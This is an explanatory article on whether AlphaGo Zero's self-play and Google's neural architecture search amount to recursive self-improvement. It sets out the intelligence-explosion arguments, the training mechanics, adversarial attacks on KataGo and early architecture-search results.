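# How self-play and automated architecture search were misread as recursive self-improvement

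## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make improvements, so that each round of improvement helps to produce the next. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it since the 1960s, for most of that time without a working example. Some of them expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability informally called "foom". In 2017, two working systems became part of the discussion. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and Google's AutoML project used one neural network to design others. Some press reports described such systems as AI that improves or reproduces itself. How well that description fits depends on what gets better in each case and what does the improving.

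### Networks, training and settings

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored value (a weight), adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. The network processes an example, then a fixed procedure measures the error in the output and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. After millions of these adjustments, the network may be good at recognising faces or translating French.

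Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards instead of worked examples. The program acts and receives a score, such as a win or a loss, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to good scores more likely.

The architecture of a network is its layout: its layers, their sizes and the connections between them. Ordinary training changes the weights but not the architecture or the settings that engineers choose beforehand, such as the size of each weight update, the length of the training run and the rule for assigning rewards. Good choices of architecture and settings produce a network that learns faster or performs better in the end, and engineers have traditionally found them through experience and many trial runs. So a network can improve enormously during training while the procedure that improves it stays as the programmers wrote it.

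### The argument for an explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected its successors to be designed entirely by other machines, and he declined to guess what principles those machines would devise.

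In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out Good's reasoning. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design a successor more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. This assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Good's argument gives no reason to think that it always will.

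Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea at much greater length in 2008, in blog posts that appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky starts with the optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a huge space of possibilities. Engineers routinely arrange car parts into a vehicle, which random shuffling would almost never do. Natural selection, which produced cats, is also an optimisation process.

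On Yudkowsky's account, the optimiser and the thing it optimises have been separate for nearly all of history. Natural selection improves genes, but the genes rarely change how natural selection works (sex is one of the exceptions). People improve their science, but with brains of the same design as the first farmers had. Yudkowsky calls the part that stays fixed a "protected" level. An AI able to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with would have no protected level doing the optimising. Suppose someone asks such an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. The job resembles ordinary programming, except that the AI itself uses the old method. It "closes the loop", in Yudkowsky's phrase, when it installs the new method and starts the next job with a better memory.

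Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest from a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year and $20 after two, so the total, y, grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate, which gives an exponential curve. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why a trend from before the loop closed might be a poor guide to what came after, though he did not think equations like these could describe a real AI.

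A closed loop can also stop producing improvements, and Yudkowsky's posts give two examples. An optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine code, can compile its own source code, but this speeds it up only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected that a self-improving AI would either stall like these or explode, with only a "keyhole" of possible cases in between that would produce smooth, moderate growth. He thought the full explosion would come once an AI could do the work of AI researchers, understanding AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

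The case against the middle course relies heavily on evolution. Natural selection seems to have produced the human brain without hitting diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for an intelligent designer to hit them sooner. But this argument draws on a single history of a very different kind of optimiser, and Yudkowsky conceded in the first of these posts that it was all still "mere analogic reasoning".

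Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the question into a single ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort: the higher it is, the less each unit of work achieves. As long as people supply the effort, optimisation power depends on budgets and staff. Bostrom calls the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement the "crossover". After that point, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence, and the pace of growth depends largely on recalcitrance. If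 recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like the value of a bond whose interest is reinvested. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is steady, and if it falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff to superintelligence, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes to days, and considered the slow one least likely.

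Bostrom thought recalcitrance was falling, partly because of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, while exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. A second *Summary* of the paper concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. This counts against expecting an explosion from more chips alone, but it bears less on the case Yudkowsky had in mind, where the gains come from better algorithms.

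### The dispute of 2008

Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They disagreed chiefly over whether a single system could get far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks, or whether many firms would accumulate and trade knowledge, so that all of them advanced more or less together. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in private, use the better tools to improve them again, and eventually dominate most industries. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, partly to speed up its own work, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he expected minds to be much the same. Yudkowsky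 answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better text editor doesn't improve the brain of the person using it. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better improves the team's performance by 2.5%; if it accounts for half, the improvement is 25%, which might be enough to find the next improvement. Hanson replied that economies are already full of things that speed one another up, and that these usually add up to plain exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Neither had a strong loop to examine, so they argued over which past events made a fair comparison, and they resumed the argument in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero.

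### Three levels of improvement

When someone describes an AI as improving itself, the words can refer to quite different arrangements:

- **Level 1: a fixed learner gets better at a task.** A network trains on X-ray images and makes fewer mistakes each week. Its weights change. The training procedure does not.
- **Level 2: a fixed search finds better learners.** A program tries out many architectures or settings, trains a network with each, and keeps those that learn best. The networks improve as learners, but they do none of the searching.
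- **Level 3: the improved product becomes the improver.** Whatever comes out of one round does the work of the next.

Only level 3 is recursive self-improvement. A level 2 search may keep track of what has worked and propose better designs over time, but it remains at level 2 as long as those designs play no part in designing their successors. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar line in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), writing that a recursive system has to get "better at getting better". That standard excludes genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, and systems that merely receive more memory or faster processors. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met the standard.

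Writers also disagree about what the "self" is. Yudkowsky pictured one AI rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a whole research operation, made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Using more AI in the laboratory is not enough to meet this definition, and a better component may not make the whole operation better at research. Yampolskiy was stricter about people. He did not count scientists building AI with steadily improving software as self-improvement, because the scientists are not improving themselves. The wider definition is more useful for research that people and machines share, but anyone using it has to specify which part of the work the improved product has taken over.

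Everyday usage is looser than either. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported on models that keep learning after release, an approach "known technically as recursive self-improvement". A model that picks up new facts or skills every day by an unchanging method is at level 1, no matter how long it does so.

### What compounding does

Some arithmetic shows why level 3 gets so much attention. Suppose the first round makes a system 10% better at improving itself, and each later round yields r times the gain of the round before. With r = 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Chalmers uses this series to illustrate how the proportionality thesis could fail. The gains never total more than 10% / (1 − 0.5), or 20%, however many rounds follow. With r = 1, every round adds another 10% and the total never levels off.

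| r | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 10 | Sum after 20 rounds | Limit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.02% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 3.9% | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 200% | none |
| 1.1 | 11% | 24% | 573% | none |

These sums are approximate because they add the gains, while real gains multiply. A 10% gain followed by a 5% gain makes 15.5%, not 15%. Multiplying raises the 20% limit to about 21% and the 100% limit to about 165%, but the dividing line stays at r = 1. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if each leads to 1.0006 more. A very small difference in r can decide the outcome, which is one reason people who agree on nearly everything else about AI can disagree about foom.

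Closing the loop makes an explosion possible but doesn't make it likely. The compiler, for example, falls far below the line. Yampolskiy suggests that one might gain perhaps 20% in speed from the first run on its own code, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more, so r is 0.15 from the first round to the second. This is a level 3 loop because the compiler's product becomes the improver, but the new compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one, only faster, and soon there is nothing left to optimize.

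r has meaning only in a closed loop. If engineers get a 10% gain from the same search program every year for ten years, they have not demonstrated r = 1, because no year's product helped to make the next. Likewise, shrinking gains at level 1 or level 2 are not evidence that r would be below 1 if someone closed the loop.

A single number is also a rather crude description of a real research operation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks it into four parts: how much a more capable AI could speed up further research, what fraction of that benefit gets through, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how long each one takes to feed back. The delay matters because r is defined per round, not per year. If r = 1 but each round takes twice as long as the last, the total still grows without limit, but the growth soon becomes very slow. The fraction that gets through,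 which the paper calls operational closure, is separate from how much the AI does unaided. A laboratory can have high closure with many people involved if its staff quickly check and adopt AI-generated results, while a highly autonomous workflow has low closure if its results fail evaluation or are never used in the next system.

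## How did AlphaGo Zero get better by playing itself?

Self-play is training in which a program produces its own training data by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero repeated a loop in which it played games, trained its network on them, and used the improved network to play the next batch. Because this loop resembles compounding self-improvement, it is especially important to distinguish the parts of the program that a round of training changed from those it left alone.

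Go is a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier programs learned first from human games. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games and learned by self-play, starting from random moves. Backgammon and chess programs had used self-play since at least the 1990s, and AlphaGo Lee had trained part of its network that way.

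### One round of the loop

The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player about to move) and 1 (a certain win). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

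The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest p. It first looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move of its training games, taking about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

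U = c_puct · P · √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the move has been visited, and c_puct is a constant. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as visits increase, so the choice of move eventually depends on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for every move on the path there.

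The number of visits to each move then gives a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, π is each move's share of the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, the program plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally explores a move to which the network gave a low probability.

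π is usually much stronger than p, because p is a snap judgement of one position while π draws on evaluations of many later ones. Where a line of play runs to the end of the game, the rules supply the true result. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules give the winner, z, which is 1 for every position in which the eventual winner was about to move and −1 for the others. Nothing else from outside the program tells it whether it is playing well.

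Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual and predicted results. The term −πᵀ log p multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds these up and reverses the sign. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move with a high search probability. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It discourages extreme weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

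In an invented position with three reasonable moves, A, B and C, the network gives p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and v = 0.2, so A looks best and the position looks slightly favourable. After 100 simulations, the moves have 60, 30 and 10 visits and average values Q of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. With c_puct = 1, the bonuses are 0.6 × 10/61, 0.3 × 10/31 and 0.1 × 10/11, all between 0.09 and 0.10. Adding these to Q gives about 0.20, 0.40 and −0.01, so the next simulation goes to B. If B continues to do well, the final counts might be 400, 1,120 and 80, which makes π = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05).

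The program plays B and eventually wins, so z = 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.25 ln 0.60 + 0.70 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.10), or about 1.09. If training moved the outputs to p = (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and v = 0.3, the terms would fall to 0.49 and 0.91. The second term reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when p equals π. If the program had lost, training would have pushed v down instead, even if B was a good move. Single results are therefore noisy, and the method relies on millions of games to average out the noise.

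After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it began generating the self-play games, in batches of 25,000. Its searches started from better guesses, so the same 1,600 simulations produced a stronger π for the network to imitate. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement, explained that each round added only a little strength.

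### The two runs

DeepMind ran this procedure twice, from scratch each time. The shorter run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. Its network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut that carries the block's input past them. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, in fast test games. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match.

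The longer run took about 40 days and 29 million games, with a network of 40 blocks. AlphaGo Zero then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 327-point lead predicts winning about 87% of games, close to the 89% in the match.

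Progress was very fast at first and then slowed sharply. Silver and Hassabis put Crazy Stone, one of the better programs from before AlphaGo, at roughly 1,900, and AlphaGo Lee's rating was 3,739. The shorter run began with random moves, so it must have gained more than 1,800 points in its first day and a half to reach AlphaGo Lee's level. The longer run finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, which averages under 40 points a day over the 38 or so days after the first 36 hours. The comparison is rough because the runs used networks of different sizes, but both learning curves rise steeply and then flatten.

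One likely cause is that a network of fixed size can learn only part of what the search finds. Even after 40 days, the network playing without search was rated 3,055, which was 2,130 points below the complete program. Most of the finished player's advantage over a good amateur program therefore depended on the network and the search working together, and the search did not change during the run.

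The program also learned things in a different order from a human student. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that people had not known. But it learned ladders only late in training, though they are among the first things beginners learn. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board.

### What the run never changed

Silver and colleagues describe training as autonomous, with no human intervention once it had started. Before it started, people had supplied a good deal:

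- **The rules.** The search used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. The program also had the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting it makes no difference to play.
- **The network design.** The engineers adapted it from the best image-recognition networks of the time.
- **The search method.** Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, and Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes AlphaGo's techniques as the culmination of decades of work by many researchers.
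- **The loss and the training procedure.** These include the 55% rule, the number of simulations, and a schedule that cut the size of the weight updates to a tenth after 400,000 steps and to a tenth of that after 600,000.

The search also had adjustable settings, such as c_puct. An automatic tuning program chose these using a network from a preliminary run, then chose them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. In this one respect, an earlier network helped set up the training of a later one. But engineers started the tuning between runs, and it adjusted only a few numbers in a search algorithm that stayed the same. During a run, the program changed only the network's weights and the threshold for resigning lost games.

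### How much of the gain came from self-play?

The announcement compared AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Lee, but DeepMind had redesigned the program between the two, so it is a mistake to credit self-play with the whole difference. To measure the effect of the redesign, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games, so that only the architecture differed. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain layers with residual blocks added over 600 Elo. Merging its separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions into one added about 600 more.

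Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master is a second way to separate the sources of the gain. Master had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method as Zero, but it started by learning from human games and kept some handmade features and the older programs' quick random playouts.

| Program | Human games in training | Design | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | New | 3,055 |
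| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Old | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Old | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | New, plus hand-made features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | New | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Master, which still learned from human games, was already 1,119 points above Lee. Starting with random play and dropping the hand-made parts can therefore account for at most the remaining 327 points. Learning without human data explains a small part of the jump, but that doesn't make self-play unimportant, because Master used it heavily too.

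The team also compared self-play with imitation directly, by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human moves. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54% right against AlphaGo Zero's 49%, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Self-play therefore produced a much stronger player than imitation did with the same architecture.

All these attributions are rough. The measurements come from different experiments, and a better architecture may help more when the training data are better, so the 1,119 points between Lee and Master can't be reliably explained as two gains of 600, even though the totals roughly match. Ratings also tend to come out too high when programs mostly play one another, so the team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play. On the day of the announcement, Gian-Carlo Pascutto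 (2017), who went on to write the open-source program Leela Zero, remarked in the mailing-list post *AlphaGo Zero* that the architecture gains were much higher than other Go programmers had reported, and suspected that training the two outputs jointly was the reason. Pascutto also wrote that with a bad choice of network "you won't come close", and that a good one could bring massively better results.

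Later work on KataGo, an open-source program trained by the same general method, bears this out. Its developer, David Wu, kept the self-play loop much the same but gave the network extra things to predict, such as who would own each point at the end of the game, and changed both the network's layout and the way it generates games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that these changes made training "several orders of magnitude" more efficient than in earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo.

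People still make changes that self-play does not produce by itself. KataGo's current run began in November 2020, and by mid-2026 volunteers' computers had contributed over 95 million games. During the run, people switched it to larger networks, a new architecture and a new kind of search. In April 2026 an outside group supplied the strongest network on the site, and KataGo began using it to generate games. A release the next month, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), added a training algorithm that "trains a lot faster" than the ones before it.

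### Four chips to play, thousands to train

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Lee had used 48 TPUs, and AlphaGo Fan had used 176 graphics processors (GPUs). DeepMind's announcement charted this decline in the hardware used for play, which could easily give the impression that the new program had taken little computing power to train.

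Training took far more computing power. Updating the network used 64 GPUs, and the self-play games needed much more. If a game lasts 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, it takes 80 seconds, and 4.9 million games played one after another would take over 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed to play about 1,500 games at once.

AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train its network, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017). The finished program again played on four TPUs, so generating its training games took 1,250 times as many chips as playing a match.

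### What AlphaZero generalised

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, without the parts of AlphaGo Zero that depended on features of Go. It didn't rotate or reflect positions, because doing so in chess or shogi changes the game. Chess often ends in a draw, so the network predicted an expected result instead of a chance of winning. AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game test for new networks and always generated games with the latest weights. The settings were the same for all three games, except for the amount of random noise, which depended on how many legal moves a position usually has.

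In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and drew two. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It did not play the 40-day version. The team noted that Master and AlphaGo Zero had ultimately trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero, and chose not to repeat that effort.

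Silver and colleagues had shown that one learning method could master three different games. But the team trained a separate network for each game, and training at chess did not improve play at Go. People also had to write out each game's rules and decide how to represent its positions and moves as numbers. The representation of a chess move, for example, covers 4,672 possibilities. All three are two-player games in which both sides see everything and the rules settle the result, so a program can score its own games without help.

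### The holes that self-play left

In ordinary play, programs of this type remain stronger than any person. In July, 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one. But Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the second game by choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and then protecting his lead.

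Far weaker players can beat KataGo without a handicap if they know where to attack. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of these games, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won over 97% of games when KataGo played at settings well above human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for every move.

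Amateurs easily beat the adversary. Against KataGo, it steers the game so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a smaller group. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the adversary is one move from capturing it, and then loses the whole ring. Human experts have learned the trick and used it against several leading programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developer had already found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo around 2020 or 2021, according to their post as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

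In theory, self-play under ideal conditions leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because the program would keep losing games to itself through any weakness until training removed it. In practice, training can remove a weakness only after the program happens to find it. Two copies of KataGo share the same blind spot, so they rarely build or attack rings, and their games contain few examples to learn from. A high rating against similar opponents doesn't reveal this gap. Elo also reduces strength to a single number, so it can't represent the cycle here, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

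Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest one in December 2022, by starting a small share of the self-play games from hand-written ring positions. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move. It won 27% at 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. After the developer added positions from this attack to the training, another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

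They next tried training a defender and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender did well against every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. So the training did make attacks harder, particularly when the defender had time to search.

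The third repair was to change the network. KataGo's developer had blamed convolutional layers, which process each part of the board with its immediate surroundings and so might judge a large ring by local signs alone. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. They concluded that self-play was a likely cause, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may settle into a flawed way of judging groups. They did not rule out that a deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

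In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated residual and transformer blocks, which cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% and improved ordinary play. The network was also better at judging rings and at reading ladders, the pattern that AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn. It is less clear how well the network would resist an adversary trained specifically to beat it, because defending against a fixed attack had been the easy part in the earlier experiments.

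The more ambitious proposals change the program's opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with much less computing power, since the attacker in their arms race used 18 times as much as the defender. KataGo's May 2026 release made a smaller change, adding experimental support for training transformers.

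## How did Google's software design neural networks?

DeepMind's engineers chose the architecture of AlphaGo Zero's network by hand. In neural architecture search, a program proposes the designs, but only from a search space, a set of options that people define in advance.

*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) dates the first attempts to automate the design of neural networks to the late 1980s. The idea got little attention until Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to design others. Zoph and Le both worked at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group.

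### A network that writes designs

The controller, the network that proposes designs, is a recurrent network. It produces a sequence one item at a time, with each item depending on the ones before it. For image recognition, the sequence describes a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge. For every layer, the controller picks a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same numbers, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. A design that begins "3, 5, 36" has a first layer of 36 filters, each three rows high and five columns wide. The controller also picks which earlier layers feed into each new one.

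Three choices with four options each make 64 possible layers. A network of 15 layers therefore has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible descriptions, even before counting the connections. No program could try more than a tiny fraction of them, so the controller has to learn from the ones it does try. One round goes like this:

1. The controller writes a list of choices, drawing each one at random according to its current probabilities.
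2. The software builds the network on the list, called the child network, and trains it from scratch for 50 epochs (passes through the training images).
3. It tests the child on 5,000 images that were not in the training set. The reward is the accuracy cubed, which stretches the differences between good networks.
4. A learning rule adjusts the controller's weights, so that the choices behind high rewards become more likely.

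Ordinary training can't do the last step, because it works by measuring how a tiny change in each number affects the error. A filter has three rows or five, with nothing in between. Zoph and Le used a rule from 1992 called REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of the choices instead:

change in θ ∝ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

Here θ stands for the controller's weights, m is the number of child networks in the batch, and Rₖ is the reward of child k. P is the probability that the controller gave to choice aₜ, given the choices before it. The symbol ∇ marks the direction to move the weights to make that choice more likely. The baseline, b, is a running average of earlier rewards. The rule makes all the choices that produced a child more likely if its reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below.

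Suppose the controller chooses only the filter height and gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25. Child A has a filter height of 3 and reaches 90% accuracy. Child B has a filter height of 7 and reaches 80%. Their rewards are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.8³ = 0.512. If the baseline is 0.60, A's reward is 0.129 above it and B's is 0.088 below it.

The controller computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the score of the chosen option increases the logarithm of its probability at a rate of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and raising any other option's score lowers it at a rate of 0.25. So the changes in the scores, averaged over the two children, are:

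- height 3: (0.75 × 0.129 + 0.25 × 0.088) / 2 = +0.059
- height 7: (−0.75 × 0.088 − 0.25 × 0.129) / 2 = −0.049
- heights 1 and 5: (−0.25 × 0.129 + 0.25 × 0.088) / 2 = −0.005

If the step size is 1, height 3 now has a probability of 0.265 and height 7 has 0.238, while the other two stay just under 0.25. Without the baseline, both rewards would have counted in favor of the heights that earned them, and height 7 would have risen to 0.273 even though child B did worse than average. Over many rounds these errors would cancel out, but the controller would need more child networks to learn the same thing.

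A real design contains dozens of choices but receives only one reward, so a bad choice in a good network is rewarded too. As with moves in Go, it takes many trials to tell the good choices from the bad. Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight child networks at a time, using 800 GPUs at once. The child networks started with six layers, and the software added two more layers after every 1,600 designs.

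### What the first search found

The main test was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. After the search had trained 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le took the one with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings, and trained it fully. They did this for several versions of the search space.

| Design | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
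| Search, basic version | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Search, with a choice of stride | 2.5 million | 6.01% |
| Search, with pooling layers | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| The same, after people added 40 filters to every layer | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, designed by hand | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, designed by hand | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

When the controller could also choose the stride, which is the distance a filter moves at each step, the result was slightly worse because the larger space was harder to search. Pooling layers shrink the image as it passes through the network. In the version that used them, people fixed their positions and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each, instead of 39 separate layers.

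The best-known result, the 3.65% error, is thus partly the work of people. The search reached 4.47%, and widening every layer by hand lowered that to 3.65%. Zoph and Le compared this with DenseNet's 3.74%, and noted that DenseNet-BC did better with a space-saving technique that their search didn't use. Still, the controller had started with random choices and ended up close to the best that specialists had managed. Its design choices also mattered, since removing all the connections that skip layers from the 15-layer network raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%.

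A second search looked for networks that could predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The controller designed the recurrent cell, the calculation that updates a network's memory after each word. Most language models of the time used a cell called the LSTM, which dates from 1997. The controller filled in a tree of operations, choosing at each point whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four functions to apply to the result. These choices allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, of which the controller could test 15,000.

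The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, meaning that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 62.4 equally likely words. The previous record was 66.0. The cell's first few steps resembled an LSTM's. It also worked on tasks other than the one it was designed for, setting a record at predicting text letter by letter and slightly improving a Google translation system whose settings engineers had tuned for LSTMs.

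### NASNet

Training thousands of networks on small photographs took a lot of computing power, and doing the same with large ones would have been impractical. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) instead searched for a small piece of a network, called a cell, and stacked copies of it. They found the cell using CIFAR-10, then used it to build a much bigger network for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They called the result NASNet.

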